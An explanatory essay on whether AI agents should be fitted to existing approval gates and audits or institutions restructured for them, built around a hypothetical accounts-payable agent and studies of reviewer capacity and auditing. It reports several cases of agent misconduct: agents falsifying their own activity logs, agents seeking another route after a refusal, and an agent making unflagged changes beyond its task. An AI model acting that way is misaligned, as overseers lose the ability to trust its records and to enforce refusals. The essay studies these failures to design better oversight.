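# Should AI agents fit existing institutions, or should institutions be restructured for them?

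## What the dispute is about

Organisations control work by deciding who may do what, requiring approval before certain steps, and checking the records afterwards. They developed these controls for human workers, but companies and public agencies have now begun to give some of the same work to AI agents. The dispute is over whether to put agents through the existing approvals and audits or to change those controls, and perhaps the job roles and laws behind them, to suit the agents. An institution here means an organisation or a body of law, together with the roles, rules and procedures by which it assigns authority and responsibility.

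### Agents, approval gates and audits

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions, such as sending a payment, through software tools. The Inter-American Development Bank contrasts agents with the more familiar generative tools, which respond to a prompt and leave any further action to the user. The boundary is loose, and the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is no agreed definition. Most agents that organisations now adopt consist of a language model that does the planning, instructions, sometimes a memory, and tools for writing to files, changing databases or making transactions.

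IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, two properties that casual talk of "autonomy" conflates. An agent's action-space is the range of things it may do, including whether it can alter a database or only read it, and whether it can reach systems outside the company. Its autonomy is how far it chooses when and how to act. An agent that follows a rigid script but can empty a bank account has a wide action-space and little autonomy. A manager would want different controls on that agent than on a research agent, which has a narrow action-space and high autonomy if it plans freely but can only read documents.

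Two kinds of control matter most here. An approval gate is a point in a process where work stops until an authorised person or body consents. An audit is an independent check, usually after the fact, of whether records show that work followed the rules. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, revised its manual *Federal Internal Control Standards* in May 2025. The manual distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an unwanted event before it occurs, from detective controls, which discover the event in time to correct it. Under the manual, managers should consider preventive controls first because these generally cost less and work better against fraud and improper payments.

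Gates and audits serve four purposes. They catch errors, since a second person may notice what the first one missed. They also make fraud harder. Banks have long applied the maker-checker rule, which bars whoever initiates a transaction from approving it. GAO generalises this rule as segregation of duties, meaning that different people should authorise a transaction, record it, review it and handle the money, though it notes that two employees who collude can still defeat the arrangement. Gates also assign responsibility, because the person who consents does so within a known scope of authority. Finally, both gates and audits use and produce evidence, including signatures, logs and supporting documents, that an examiner can later inspect.

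A system that only gives advice leaves all of this in place. When a model scores a loan application, an officer still reads the score and signs, and the signature means the same thing as before. In the opinion piece *Governing agentic intelligence in regulated financial environments*, Khuperkar, the founder of an AI vendor, argues that a faulty recommendation creates rework, whereas a faulty agent may already have affected a customer or a ledger before anyone can intervene.

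Agents make each of the four purposes harder to serve. Errors can spread because one agent's output may become another's input. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads other agents to reorder too much or too little. Segregation of duties depends on the two parties being independent. Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that apparently distinct agents can share an underlying model and its systematic errors, so the separation may be nominal if a company has one copy of a model check another copy's work.

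Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, point out that rules on authority, negligence and consent assume that a person decided something, and that removing the person from the critical step leaves it unclear who exercised judgement. The problem gets worse over time because, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), an agent is an instruction that keeps running, and it may run on after the person who gave the instruction has moved to another job. In a survey cited there, 82 per cent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved. The survey was done for a vendor of control tools, so the figure is at best a rough indication. *Who Can Say No?* also describes agents that falsified their own activity logs during an evaluation in July 2026, so an audit is of little use if it relies on logs the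 agent can edit.

### The two positions

Adaptation is the position that agents should be built to fit existing approvals, audits and laws, at least at first. In Khuperkar's version for banking, the agent becomes the "maker", who prepares an action, and a named human remains the "checker", who approves it. The agent cannot write directly to the bank's core systems, so nothing reaches a customer without human consent. Auditors already understand and trust this division of roles.

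Desai and Riedl (2025) draw on law and computer science to make a more careful case for fitting agents to existing institutions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* starts from the law of agency, the rules that apply when one person acts on another's behalf. They treat the law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and ask engineers to meet it by technical means, such as interfaces that determine what one program may request of another. They do not want courts to discipline software with the incentives and penalties that work on people. They conclude that existing governance can then suffice, provided that developers keep improving the training that aligns models with human values. This is the strongest form of the case for adaptation because it keeps the institution's duties fixed without treating an agent as an employee.

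Advocates of restructuring think that approvals, audits, roles or laws should change because they were designed for humans, and agents differ from them. The best argument for this position is that human institutions depend on unwritten assumptions about people, who work at a limited speed, keep one identity and have a reputation to lose. Operators can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent, as Törnberg notes, and it may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways. A control can therefore remain in the rules after the conditions that made it work have gone. Törnberg's example is scientific publishing, where the effort of writing a paper used to limit how many papers reviewers had to read. Giving agents the roles of author and reviewer does not restore that limit.

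Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic State*, go furthest in favor of restructuring. They expect agents to change government as deeply as the invention of the bureaucratic state did in the nineteenth century, and they want public bodies to switch from managing by process to managing by outcomes. They also ask whether, in some domains, government agencies should have to justify requiring human review.

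All of these writers want someone to be accountable for what agents do. Törnberg would hold identifiable human or organisational operators accountable, using records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. Ilves and colleagues want full logs and a technical means of linking every action to a responsible entity. Some institutional changes are mainly meant to ensure accountability. For example, the Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a state project, is preparing rules and technical foundations for verifying an agent's authority, defining responsibilities and tracing actions. The writers disagree about which arrangements will secure accountability, and how much time and money those arrangements will take.

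The word "adapt" can mislead, because many writers use it to mean restructuring. IMDA, for example, advises organisations to "adapt" their internal structures to agents.

### Strictness and legal personhood

Adapting AI agents to existing institutions and restructuring institutions for them can each come with tight or loose control, so adaptation is not necessarily the more cautious option.

Khuperkar's bank is a case of strict adaptation, since it keeps the old rule and a human approves every action. Adaptation can also be lenient. Suppose a firm lets employees spend up to a small sum without prior approval and audits a sample of the receipts each quarter. If it gives a purchasing agent the same allowance and audit, it has changed no rule, but the agent spends money without a human reviewing it first.

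Proposals to restructure institutions likewise divide between tightening oversight and removing delay. Artzt and deVadoss want to tighten oversight through new legal duties for any organisation that lets an agent act without prior human review. The organisation would have to define the agent's authority in advance and bring in a human at clear thresholds, with a higher standard where jobs, housing or healthcare are at stake. The reviewer would need enough information, authority and time to stop the action. Ilves and colleagues illustrate the removal of delay with an imagined planning office, where an agent's task is to approve 90 per cent of construction permits within ten days while enforcing zoning and climate standards. Officials there handle exceptions and high-value decisions and set the measures the agent must meet, instead of moving files from desk to desk.

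Artzt and deVadoss are closer to Khuperkar than to Ilves on the amount of human review, but they agree with Ilves that the rules must change.

The dispute is also separate from the question of whether an AI agent should be a legal person. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents in the common-law sense, and uses agency law only to analyse the problems they cause. Desai and Riedl, who call agents "fundamentally software", cite scholars who would treat sufficiently advanced systems as humans. One can reject that idea and still want to restructure a great deal, as Törnberg does when he proposes new institutions and leaves accountability with the operators. A company can also be liable for what its software does without the software being a legal person. In a case that Desai and Riedl cite, Air Canada was held liable after its customer-service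 software promised a passenger a price the airline had not meant to give.

### Levels of change

"Institution" can mean anything from the order in which one employee does a task to an act of parliament. The table shows this range, using supplier payments as an example.

| Level | What restructuring could mean | Who can decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Staff check an order when the goods arrive, before any invoice does | The department |
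| Job role | A payments clerk becomes a reviewer of exceptions | The department and its personnel managers |
| Control system | Monitoring while the agent works takes over from approval of each small payment | Senior management |
| Regulator's guidance | A regulator tells banks which agent actions need human consent | The regulator |
| Statute | A law places duties on any company that delegates authority to an agent | The legislature |

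The higher levels bind more people and are usually slower to change. Guidance is the easier of the two public instruments to revise. Singapore, for example, published its framework in January 2026 and, as Baker McKenzie (2026) reports, updated it on 20 May with industry feedback and case studies.

A person can consistently favour adaptation at one level and restructuring at another. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) do so in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. They interviewed six German officials and found that oversight of digital projects was episodic. A new project or a new kind of data triggered a review by a separate compliance unit, and once the unit had approved, governance largely stopped. The researchers think that agents generate too many events for this to work, so they would move part of the oversight into the departments that use the agents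 and make it continuous. This would restructure both roles and the control system. But they recommend that developers design monitoring tools around the existing split between technical teams and subject experts, and expect to meet old, half-digitised systems. Six interviews, with participants recruited from a course that one of the researchers coordinated, cannot show how common the problem is, but they do show that the choice between adapting and restructuring has no single answer even within one agency.

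### An accounts-payable agent

A hypothetical company buys parts from several hundred suppliers. For each purchase, a clerk compares three documents: the purchase order, the record of what arrived at the warehouse, and the supplier's invoice. If they agree, the clerk proposes a payment, a second, authorized employee releases it, and auditors later examine a sample. The company now acquires an AI agent that can read the documents, match them, query discrepancies and propose payments.

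On the first day, a company that favours adaptation gives the agent the clerk's role. The agent can read the three documents and draft a payment, but it has no credentials to release money or change a supplier's bank details. A named employee approves each proposal under the limits that already apply to clerks, with a second signature for large sums. The agent's log, which it cannot edit, goes into the file the auditors already use. The company might also write what *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized firms, calls an agent charter. This single page states the agent's purpose, its permitted and forbidden actions, its human owner and how to shut it down.

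A company that favours restructuring begins with the process. *The Integrator Advantage* leans this way, treating the whole system of work as the thing to design. It recommends mapping current and target work, including every handover, exception and approval, so that nobody automates work they have misunderstood. The best-known precedent is Ford's accounts-payable department in the 1980s, which, according to *Business Process Reengineering*, spent most of its time on documents that failed to match. Ford moved to "invoiceless processing", in which staff entered information in a shared database and a computer matched three items automatically. According to strategy+business, the department originally had 500 clerks, compared with a handful at Mazda, and Ford eventually cut its staff by three-quarters. Ford used no AI, and its fixed matching rules are not evidence of how well an agent would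 exercise judgement. But the example shows that redesigning a process can save far more than speeding up each step, and that a control can survive the redesign, since Ford still matched records by other means.

The restructuring company has the warehouse check each delivery against the order as it arrives. The agent may make small payments to established suppliers when the records agree, and the former clerks handle the rest. The company also adds controls that the clerks did not need, such as a limit on the total the agent can pay in an hour, an alarm for unusual patterns, and an entry in the kind of agent register that *Who Can Say No?* recommends. A prudent manager would run the new process alongside the old one for some weeks before letting it make payments.

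A year later the adapting company still has a maker and a checker. It also has a record of proposals, corrections and refusals, which it may use to argue for a higher limit, as it might for a clerk who had done well. This is still adaptation if the company's manual already allows small payments to go out without individual approval, since the company is applying an old rule to a new worker, but if someone has to write that exception, the company has begun restructuring. The difference can be small because established standards are often more flexible than their critics suppose. GAO, for example, lets managers design alternative controls where segregation of duties is impractical, and it regards automated controls as generally more reliable than manual ones.

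Over the year, the restructuring company raises the payment limit for suppliers with clean records, lowers it for those with duplicate payments, and removes an approval step that has never changed a decision. Its auditors, who used to check only a yearly sample, now also test the monitoring system.

The two companies differ most when a payment turns out to be wrong. GAO's manual requires that only "persons acting within the scope of their authority" authorise transactions. In the adapting company, that person is the employee who approved the payment, although an employee who approves several hundred proposals a day may not have examined it. In the restructured company, nobody looked at the payment, so responsibility has to rest with the manager who set the limit under which the agent released it.

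## When human sign-off controls an agent

An employee's sign-off controls an agent only if the employee would have refused to approve a bad payment. To make that judgment, the reviewer needs time to examine the proposed action, information about its effects, and enough competence to evaluate it. The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse and must not be penalized for refusing.

When one person signs off on another's work, organisations get some of this control without planning it. A clerk prepares payments about as fast as a supervisor can check them, and the supervisor can walk over and ask why an invoice looks odd. An agent can prepare payments faster than the supervisor can check them, and its faulty work often looks as complete as its good work.

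### Time to look

Time is the one condition that a manager can check with arithmetic. A gate has enough capacity if

actions per day × minutes per review ≤ reviewer minutes per day.

Suppose, for illustration, that the company's agent proposes 2,000 payments a day, a proper check takes three minutes, and one person can do six hours of concentrated checking a day. Reviewing every payment then takes 100 hours a day, so the company needs 17 reviewers, which is probably more than the number of clerks it hoped to free for other work. With fewer reviewers, they must rush the checks or let some payments through unseen.

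Suppose also that 20 of the 2,000 payments contain an error, and that reviewers who spend thirty seconds on each payment catch 40 per cent of the errors. They find 8 errors in just under 17 hours of work. The company could instead send only the riskiest 5 per cent, or 100 payments, to reviewers who take the full three minutes and catch 90 per cent of the errors, which would take five hours. If those 100 payments include 12 of the errors, careful review finds 10.8 of them on average, but if they include only 6, it finds 5.4, fewer than hurried review of every payment.

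So approval by risk tier depends first on how well the company can rank payments by risk. A random 5 per cent of the payments would contain one error on average, but the risky tier has to contain at least nine for this approach to beat hurried review. Extra hours do little to make up for a poor ranking. If the company spends the same 17 hours on careful review, it can also check some 230 payments picked at random from the rest. But if the risky tier holds only six errors, this raises the total found to about seven, still fewer than the eight found by hurried review.

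Payments are easy to rank by size, and doing so makes sense because one fraudulent transfer can cost more than a hundred small duplicates. The probability of error is harder to judge. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. A manager therefore cannot tell from an agent's accuracy alone how much review it needs. One likely reason for the difference is that some systems' errors are easier to predict than others'.

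Organisations can also misjudge, out of habit, which work needs the most review. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, contributors with little or no responsibility for the code got work they had written with AI approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. A sensible ranking would have put these contributors' work in the upper tier for review.

Tiering also depends on what people do with the time it frees. The assumption that careful reviewers find 90 per cent of errors is generous for anything harder than matching an invoice to an order. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials in which expert peer reviewers read human-written scientific papers containing planted major errors. In one trial, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training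 packages helped only modestly. If careful reviewers of payments did no better, they would find 4 of the 12 errors in the good tier.

Finally, someone has to keep checking a small sample of payments from the lower tier. Otherwise, the company cannot know whether the tier holds 8 errors or 14, and a supplier who learns the threshold can split a large invoice into small ones to stay below it.

### A company that outgrew its reviewers

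*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents a company whose output outgrew its capacity for review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the main version. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools. The researchers analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

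By the end, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored. Pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. When that happens, either reviewers spend less time on each change or some changes go without review. The company's records are consistent with both. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests.

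Human review became lighter for pull requests in general, not just for the AI's work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled AI-authored were about as likely as others to get a human review and took about 20 per cent longer to pass it.

The effect on quality is less clear. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lost human reviews might have caught little, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people would have. The measures may also be too coarse, since they miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. The review figures cover one company over time, with no comparison group.

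Public software projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. Throughout the period, a person other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors who ran fleets of agents, the rate dropped below 30 per cent, but it had been only about 50 per cent before agentic tools were in use.

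Research on human software teams has cast doubt on approval by people far from the work. The book *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, drew on surveys by DORA, a research programme on software delivery. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board delivered changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, yet their changes failed no less often. These are correlations in self-reported data, and a company may well add approvals because its changes keep failing. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that an approval step improves quality because it takes time.

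### What the reviewer can see and judge

Many approval prompts show the reviewer a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. In 80 of the reports, users had switched the prompts off, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. The sample contains only cases that went wrong, so it does not measure how often prompts fail.

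A payment is easier to describe than a command, but the reviewer still needs the order, the delivery record and the invoice, not just the agent's statement that they match. The agent's summary may repeat its own mistake or be part of an attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind on how attackers might wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

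A reviewer may have good information and still be unable to use it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers made the agent produce a silent defect, meaning code that broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result four or five out of five.

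Programmers with more skill in the language fixed more of the defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This fits the idea that catching errors takes time, but some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defects.

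The results matter when a company chooses a reviewer. A payments clerk who has matched invoices for ten years can judge an agent's matching, but a successor who has only ever approved the agent's proposals may not be able to. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the analyst Fern Halper makes the plausible prediction that junior staff who hand routine work to agents will not learn the process they must later check. Even trained people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation in place of their own judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

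Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that sets in as a person answers one prompt after another, makes this worse. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. The Singapore Consensus records that Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell agents, have also named approval fatigue as a central weakness of such controls. Dissanayake and colleagues found that seeing an obvious failure can help, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but nearly every task in accounts payable is correct, so reviewers there would rarely have a recent failure to keep them alert.

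### Being able to refuse

A reviewer with time and skill may still approve a bad proposal to avoid a penalty for refusing it. Dan Leiva, an AI adviser interviewed by TechTarget, argues that reviewers must be able to stop an agent without penalty, or nobody will do it. The penalty can be less direct than a reprimand. In the company that He and colleagues studied, every refusal slowed growth in the number that management had promised to double.

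Even a little extra work can make reviewers accept more errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. The second group corrected less and accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI before the experiment caught more errors than people who liked it. The participants were online workers with no career at stake, so the size of the effect in a finance department could be quite different. But many approval screens also make refusing more work than approving, with one click to approve and a form to fill in to refuse.

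A company can fix much of this cheaply. It can make rejecting a payment as quick as approving it, and have someone other than the reviewer correct rejected payments. It can also follow *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and not assign reviews to anyone who gains when the agent's work is approved. This extends the maker-checker rule by counting as a maker anyone with an interest in the agent's output, such as a manager whose budget depends on it.

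For sign-off to control an agent, the agent must also be unable to get around a refusal. A human clerk who is told "no" normally stops or asks why, but according to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another route when denied permission. If an agent can reach the same result through a tool that needs no approval, the reviewer has authority in name only. The refusal therefore has to apply to the outcome, for example by blocking every payment of a rejected invoice, and software outside the agent has to enforce it.

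### Actions, tiers or limits

A company can ask people to approve each action, only the riskier actions, or the limits within which the agent acts alone. Cost gives companies a reason not to have people approve every action. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts human oversight at 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of an agent doing customer service in banking, and tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for model use, at 20 to 25 per cent. The oversight figure is widely repeated, but it comes from the consultancy's own analysis, published without a method, and leaves out fixed costs such as infrastructure. A high share also does not show that the oversight is wasteful, since tokens may simply be cheap. On these figures, halving the price of tokens would save a bank about a tenth of the agent's variable costs, while halving human review would save more than a third.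 The bank therefore has a stronger incentive to cut review, whether or not the review is catching anything.

| What people approve | How it usually fails | Adaptation or restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | Volume exceeds the reviewers' capacity and they stop looking | Adaptation, where the same rule already applied to human staff |
| Actions above a risk threshold | The errors are in the lower tier | Adaptation if the threshold is an existing one; restructuring if the company draws new tiers for agents |
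| Limits within which the agent acts | The limits are too wide, or nobody notices harm inside them | Usually restructuring, unless staff already work under such a mandate |

The entry for approving each action needs the qualification because some of these approval requirements are new. Software companies don't require programmers to get permission before each command they type. Requiring a coding agent to do so is therefore a control invented for agents, and it counts as restructuring in the strict direction under the definitions used here.

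Mike Kazmier of Banyan Software, which buys and runs software businesses, told TechTarget that his company first has agents follow the existing human process and refines that process later. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues for tiers of oversight based on the effect on the customer, the value at risk, whether the action can be undone, and uncertainty. He would send a suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new counterparty to a person, but let an agent assemble documents on its own. A bank's existing approval thresholds probably cover the value at risk, but thresholds for an agent's uncertainty would be new, so adding them would be a form of restructuring.

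In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at the network company Extreme Networks argues that people should judge an agent's outcomes and boundaries instead of reading its every action. His own example shows how this can be dangerous. An agent repairs a network fault at night and makes three further changes that are broader than anyone intended. Its constraints didn't require it to flag them, so the person who reads the log in the morning sees only a repaired fault.

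A reviewer who approves a spending limit has to foresee what could go wrong within it, which is a different skill from judging a single invoice. A limit can cap losses even when nobody is watching. If software enforces a hypothetical limit of $20,000 a day and the company notices a problem within three days, it can lose at most $60,000. There is no such guarantee when tired reviewers approve each action. But the total loss under a limit depends on how quickly the company notices the problem, so a company that approves limits must also pay for continuous monitoring while the agent works.

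Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared similar arrangements directly. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on actions that a model referred to them. A third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things.

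People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching ones, and people who wrote rules blocked about 40 per cent. The rule writers set hardly any limits, so their lower rate is weak evidence against limits. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked.

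The second group's result counts more heavily against tiering. The model had referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, along with only three legitimate ones. Even with less to read, the participants blocked only 53.9 per cent of the overreaching actions, no better than the people who had to review everything. The study has clear limits. Participants did not risk their own money or messages, the session took about eleven minutes, and Yan assigned the last recruits to the rule-writing group instead of at random. Eighteen decisions are also too few to tire anyone, so the advantage of a shorter queue might appear only over a working week.

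A company whose agent proposes six large contracts a month can review each one properly, but people cannot approve every action of an agent that takes thousands of small steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore goes too far in concluding that approving each action of an agent on a long task is "impossible by construction". Reviewers can also approve a plan before the agent starts, or approve only the steps that cannot be undone. The Singapore Consensus lists both among the alternatives.

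### Gates that rarely refuse anything

Pan wants banks to measure their checkpoints, but allows that one may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if it seldom intervenes. A checkpoint where the reviewer has refused only two of the last 2,000 payments may still deter bad proposals, assign responsibility, or satisfy a legal requirement.

Human review can work by deterrence even when the reviewer refuses nothing, because a clerk who knows that a colleague will look at each payment may never submit a false one. It is an open question whether review deters agents in the same way, and none of the experiments described above measured it. An agent has no job to lose, but if its developers train it on reviewers' decisions, it may learn to propose better payments, or merely ones that reviewers accept. Review can still deter the people around the agent, such as an employee who might alter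 its instructions or a supplier who might send a false invoice. But it deters them only while they believe that someone is looking, and staff will soon notice if the reviewer beside them is too exhausted to check.

Responsibility is a weaker argument for human sign-off than it seems. Under the test in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, responsibility requires tracing an action to a person who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. An employee who has thirty seconds to approve each payment has little chance of understanding it. Their signature records who approved the payment but shifts the blame from whoever set the workload to the employee. The manager who sets the agent's limits can take responsibility for the agent instead.

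When a statute or contract requires a person's consent, the company must obtain it, even if that person catches few errors. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act do not suit agents. A company that keeps a sign-off step only for legal reasons should record that reason and not count the step as a protection against error.

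A company can test whether a gate catches errors by planting known errors among the agent's proposals, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends, and withdrawing before payment any that reviewers let through. Refusals alone cannot show how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers have refused two proposals that contained real errors. If they catch 40 per cent of the planted errors, and real errors are about as hard to spot, there were about five real errors, of which three went through. If they catch only 10 per cent, there were about 20, of which 18 went through. With that estimate, the company can begin to consider what error rate would justify removing the gate. Planting errors may also make reviewers more careful. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing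 how their earlier work had turned out, although practice may explain part of the gain.

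## Auditing work done by agents

To judge a payment months after it was made, an auditor needs an identifiable actor, records of the actor's authority and actions, a standard to compare those actions with, and independence from the people whose work is being audited. Agents can meet some of these needs better than people can, and others much worse.

### What an auditor needs

Auditors can easily identify a human clerk because she has one employment contract and one memory, and the person they interview in March is the person who made the payment in October. An agent lacks this stability because operators can fork it into separate versions, clone it, or merge it with others, as Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out in proposals that grew out of a workshop on infrastructure for agents. The three want identifiers that track an agent's ancestry and work as well for an agent that exists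 for 20 milliseconds as for one that lasts 20 years. Agents do have one advantage over clerks, since a company can cheaply give every copy, and every run of every copy, its own credential.

Companies often keep poor records of what their employees are authorized to do. A clerk's authority may come from a job description, a table of spending limits and something her manager said in the corridor. An agent's instructions are usually text, so the company can store them word for word, with a limit and an expiry date. But an agent's credentials may let it do more than anyone intended, and it may hand part of the task to another agent. The auditor therefore has to compare the instructions and limits with the access the agent actually had.

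The main advantage of agents in an audit is that their actions are easy to record. Because an agent works through software, a company can log each document it opens and each command it sends, whereas a clerk's phone call to the warehouse may leave no record. The company has to keep the log where the agent cannot edit it, since some agents have falsified their logs.

An agent's account of its reasons is much less reliable than the log of its actions. When auditors ask a clerk why she paid an invoice, she may misremember or lie, but they can press her, question her colleagues, and discipline her if her story proves false. An agent will also give a fluent explanation, but it generates that explanation when asked, and auditors have no dependable way to check it against the computation that led to the payment. Schmitz and colleagues expect agents to help public bodies with documentation but warn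 that they may also make those bodies harder to understand, because nobody can fully explain how the underlying models work. Auditors can use an agent's explanation as a lead to check against the documents, but should not accept it as evidence by itself.

When an agent matches invoices, the auditor checks its work against the company's payment manual. The auditor can also rerun the same version of the agent on a disputed invoice, or on a hundred altered copies of it, which is impossible with a clerk. Results may vary between runs, so a single rerun proves little. Where the manual calls for judgement, for example by telling staff to query anything unusual, the auditor has less to compare the agent's work with. Schmitz and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that no formal framework for auditing agents was well established, and they urged public bodies to create standards and independent auditors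 to apply them.

An agent's operator and vendor usually hold its logs and have an interest in what an audit finds, even though the agent itself has no personal ties to the auditors and no bonus at stake. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party could keep sensitive data about agents and release it only through due process of law. An audit is also less independent if the auditor reads the logs with an AI system built on the same model as the agent, because that system may accept the agent's mistakes.

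### One disputed payment

Suppose a supplier ships 240 of the 400 brackets the company ordered but bills it $12,000 for all 400. The company pays in full. Three months later a buyer notices the shortfall, the supplier insists that the other 160 came in a second delivery, and an auditor opens the log.

In one version of the company, the agent logs in with a clerk's credential, which two of her colleagues also use. The log shows that the clerk's account proposed the payment at 10:14 and the supervisor's account released it at 10:31. The auditor cannot tell whether the agent or one of three people prepared the payment, so she does not know whom to interview or which software to test. The payment is within the clerk's $15,000 limit, but no record shows that anyone gave the agent the same limit. The clerk may well be blamed for the payment even if she never saw it.

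In the other version, the agent has its own identity, and software outside its control keeps the log. The entry records the agent, the run and the model version, which the vendor had installed nine days earlier. It includes the instruction to propose payment when the order, the delivery record and the invoice agree, and the finance manager's delegation, which let the agent propose payments of up to $15,000 until the end of June. It also shows that a named supervisor approved the payment eleven seconds after the proposal appeared on his screen. The entry lists the documents the agent opened. One was the delivery record for a different order from the same supplier, and all 400 brackets in that order had arrived.

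| Question | Shared credential | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepared the payment? | The agent or one of three people | The agent, in a known run |
| Did anyone give the agent this authority? | No record | Yes, the finance manager, up to $15,000 |
| What did it rely on? | No record | The order, the invoice and the wrong delivery record |
| Did the supervisor check? | His account released the payment | He took eleven seconds, so probably not |
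| Which other payments may be wrong? | The auditor must recheck them all | She can search for the same mismatch |
| Why did the agent open the wrong record? | Unknown | Unknown, though test runs may give a clue |
| Did the other 160 brackets arrive? | Unknown | Unknown until someone asks the warehouse |

The auditor can use the full record to establish who acted and under what authority, and to find the error. The record is not enough to resolve the dispute with the supplier, which depends on what is in the warehouse.

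Much of this record overlaps with the "agent profile" that Hadfield and colleagues propose. It would list the underlying model, the tests it has been through, the company that provides the agent, the legal person it acts for, the scope of its authority, and who granted that authority. The profile is mainly for outsiders, such as a bank deciding whether to accept a large transfer. An auditor also needs the history of the particular payment, which has to come from the company's own log.

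### Yearly samples and changing models

An auditor who checks 60 payments from a year's work assumes that the work was done in much the same way all year. If 5 per cent of payments are wrong throughout the year, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of containing at least one wrong payment. But suppose the vendor updates the agent's model every month, and one month's version gets 5 per cent of payments wrong while the other versions make no errors. Only about five of the 60 payments come from that month, so the chance of finding an error falls to about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵).

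Human departments usually change one clerk at a time. A model update is more like replacing the whole department overnight with people who have the same names. Auditors must also work out whether a good result under the old version is evidence about the new one, and a yearly sample doesn't help them do that.

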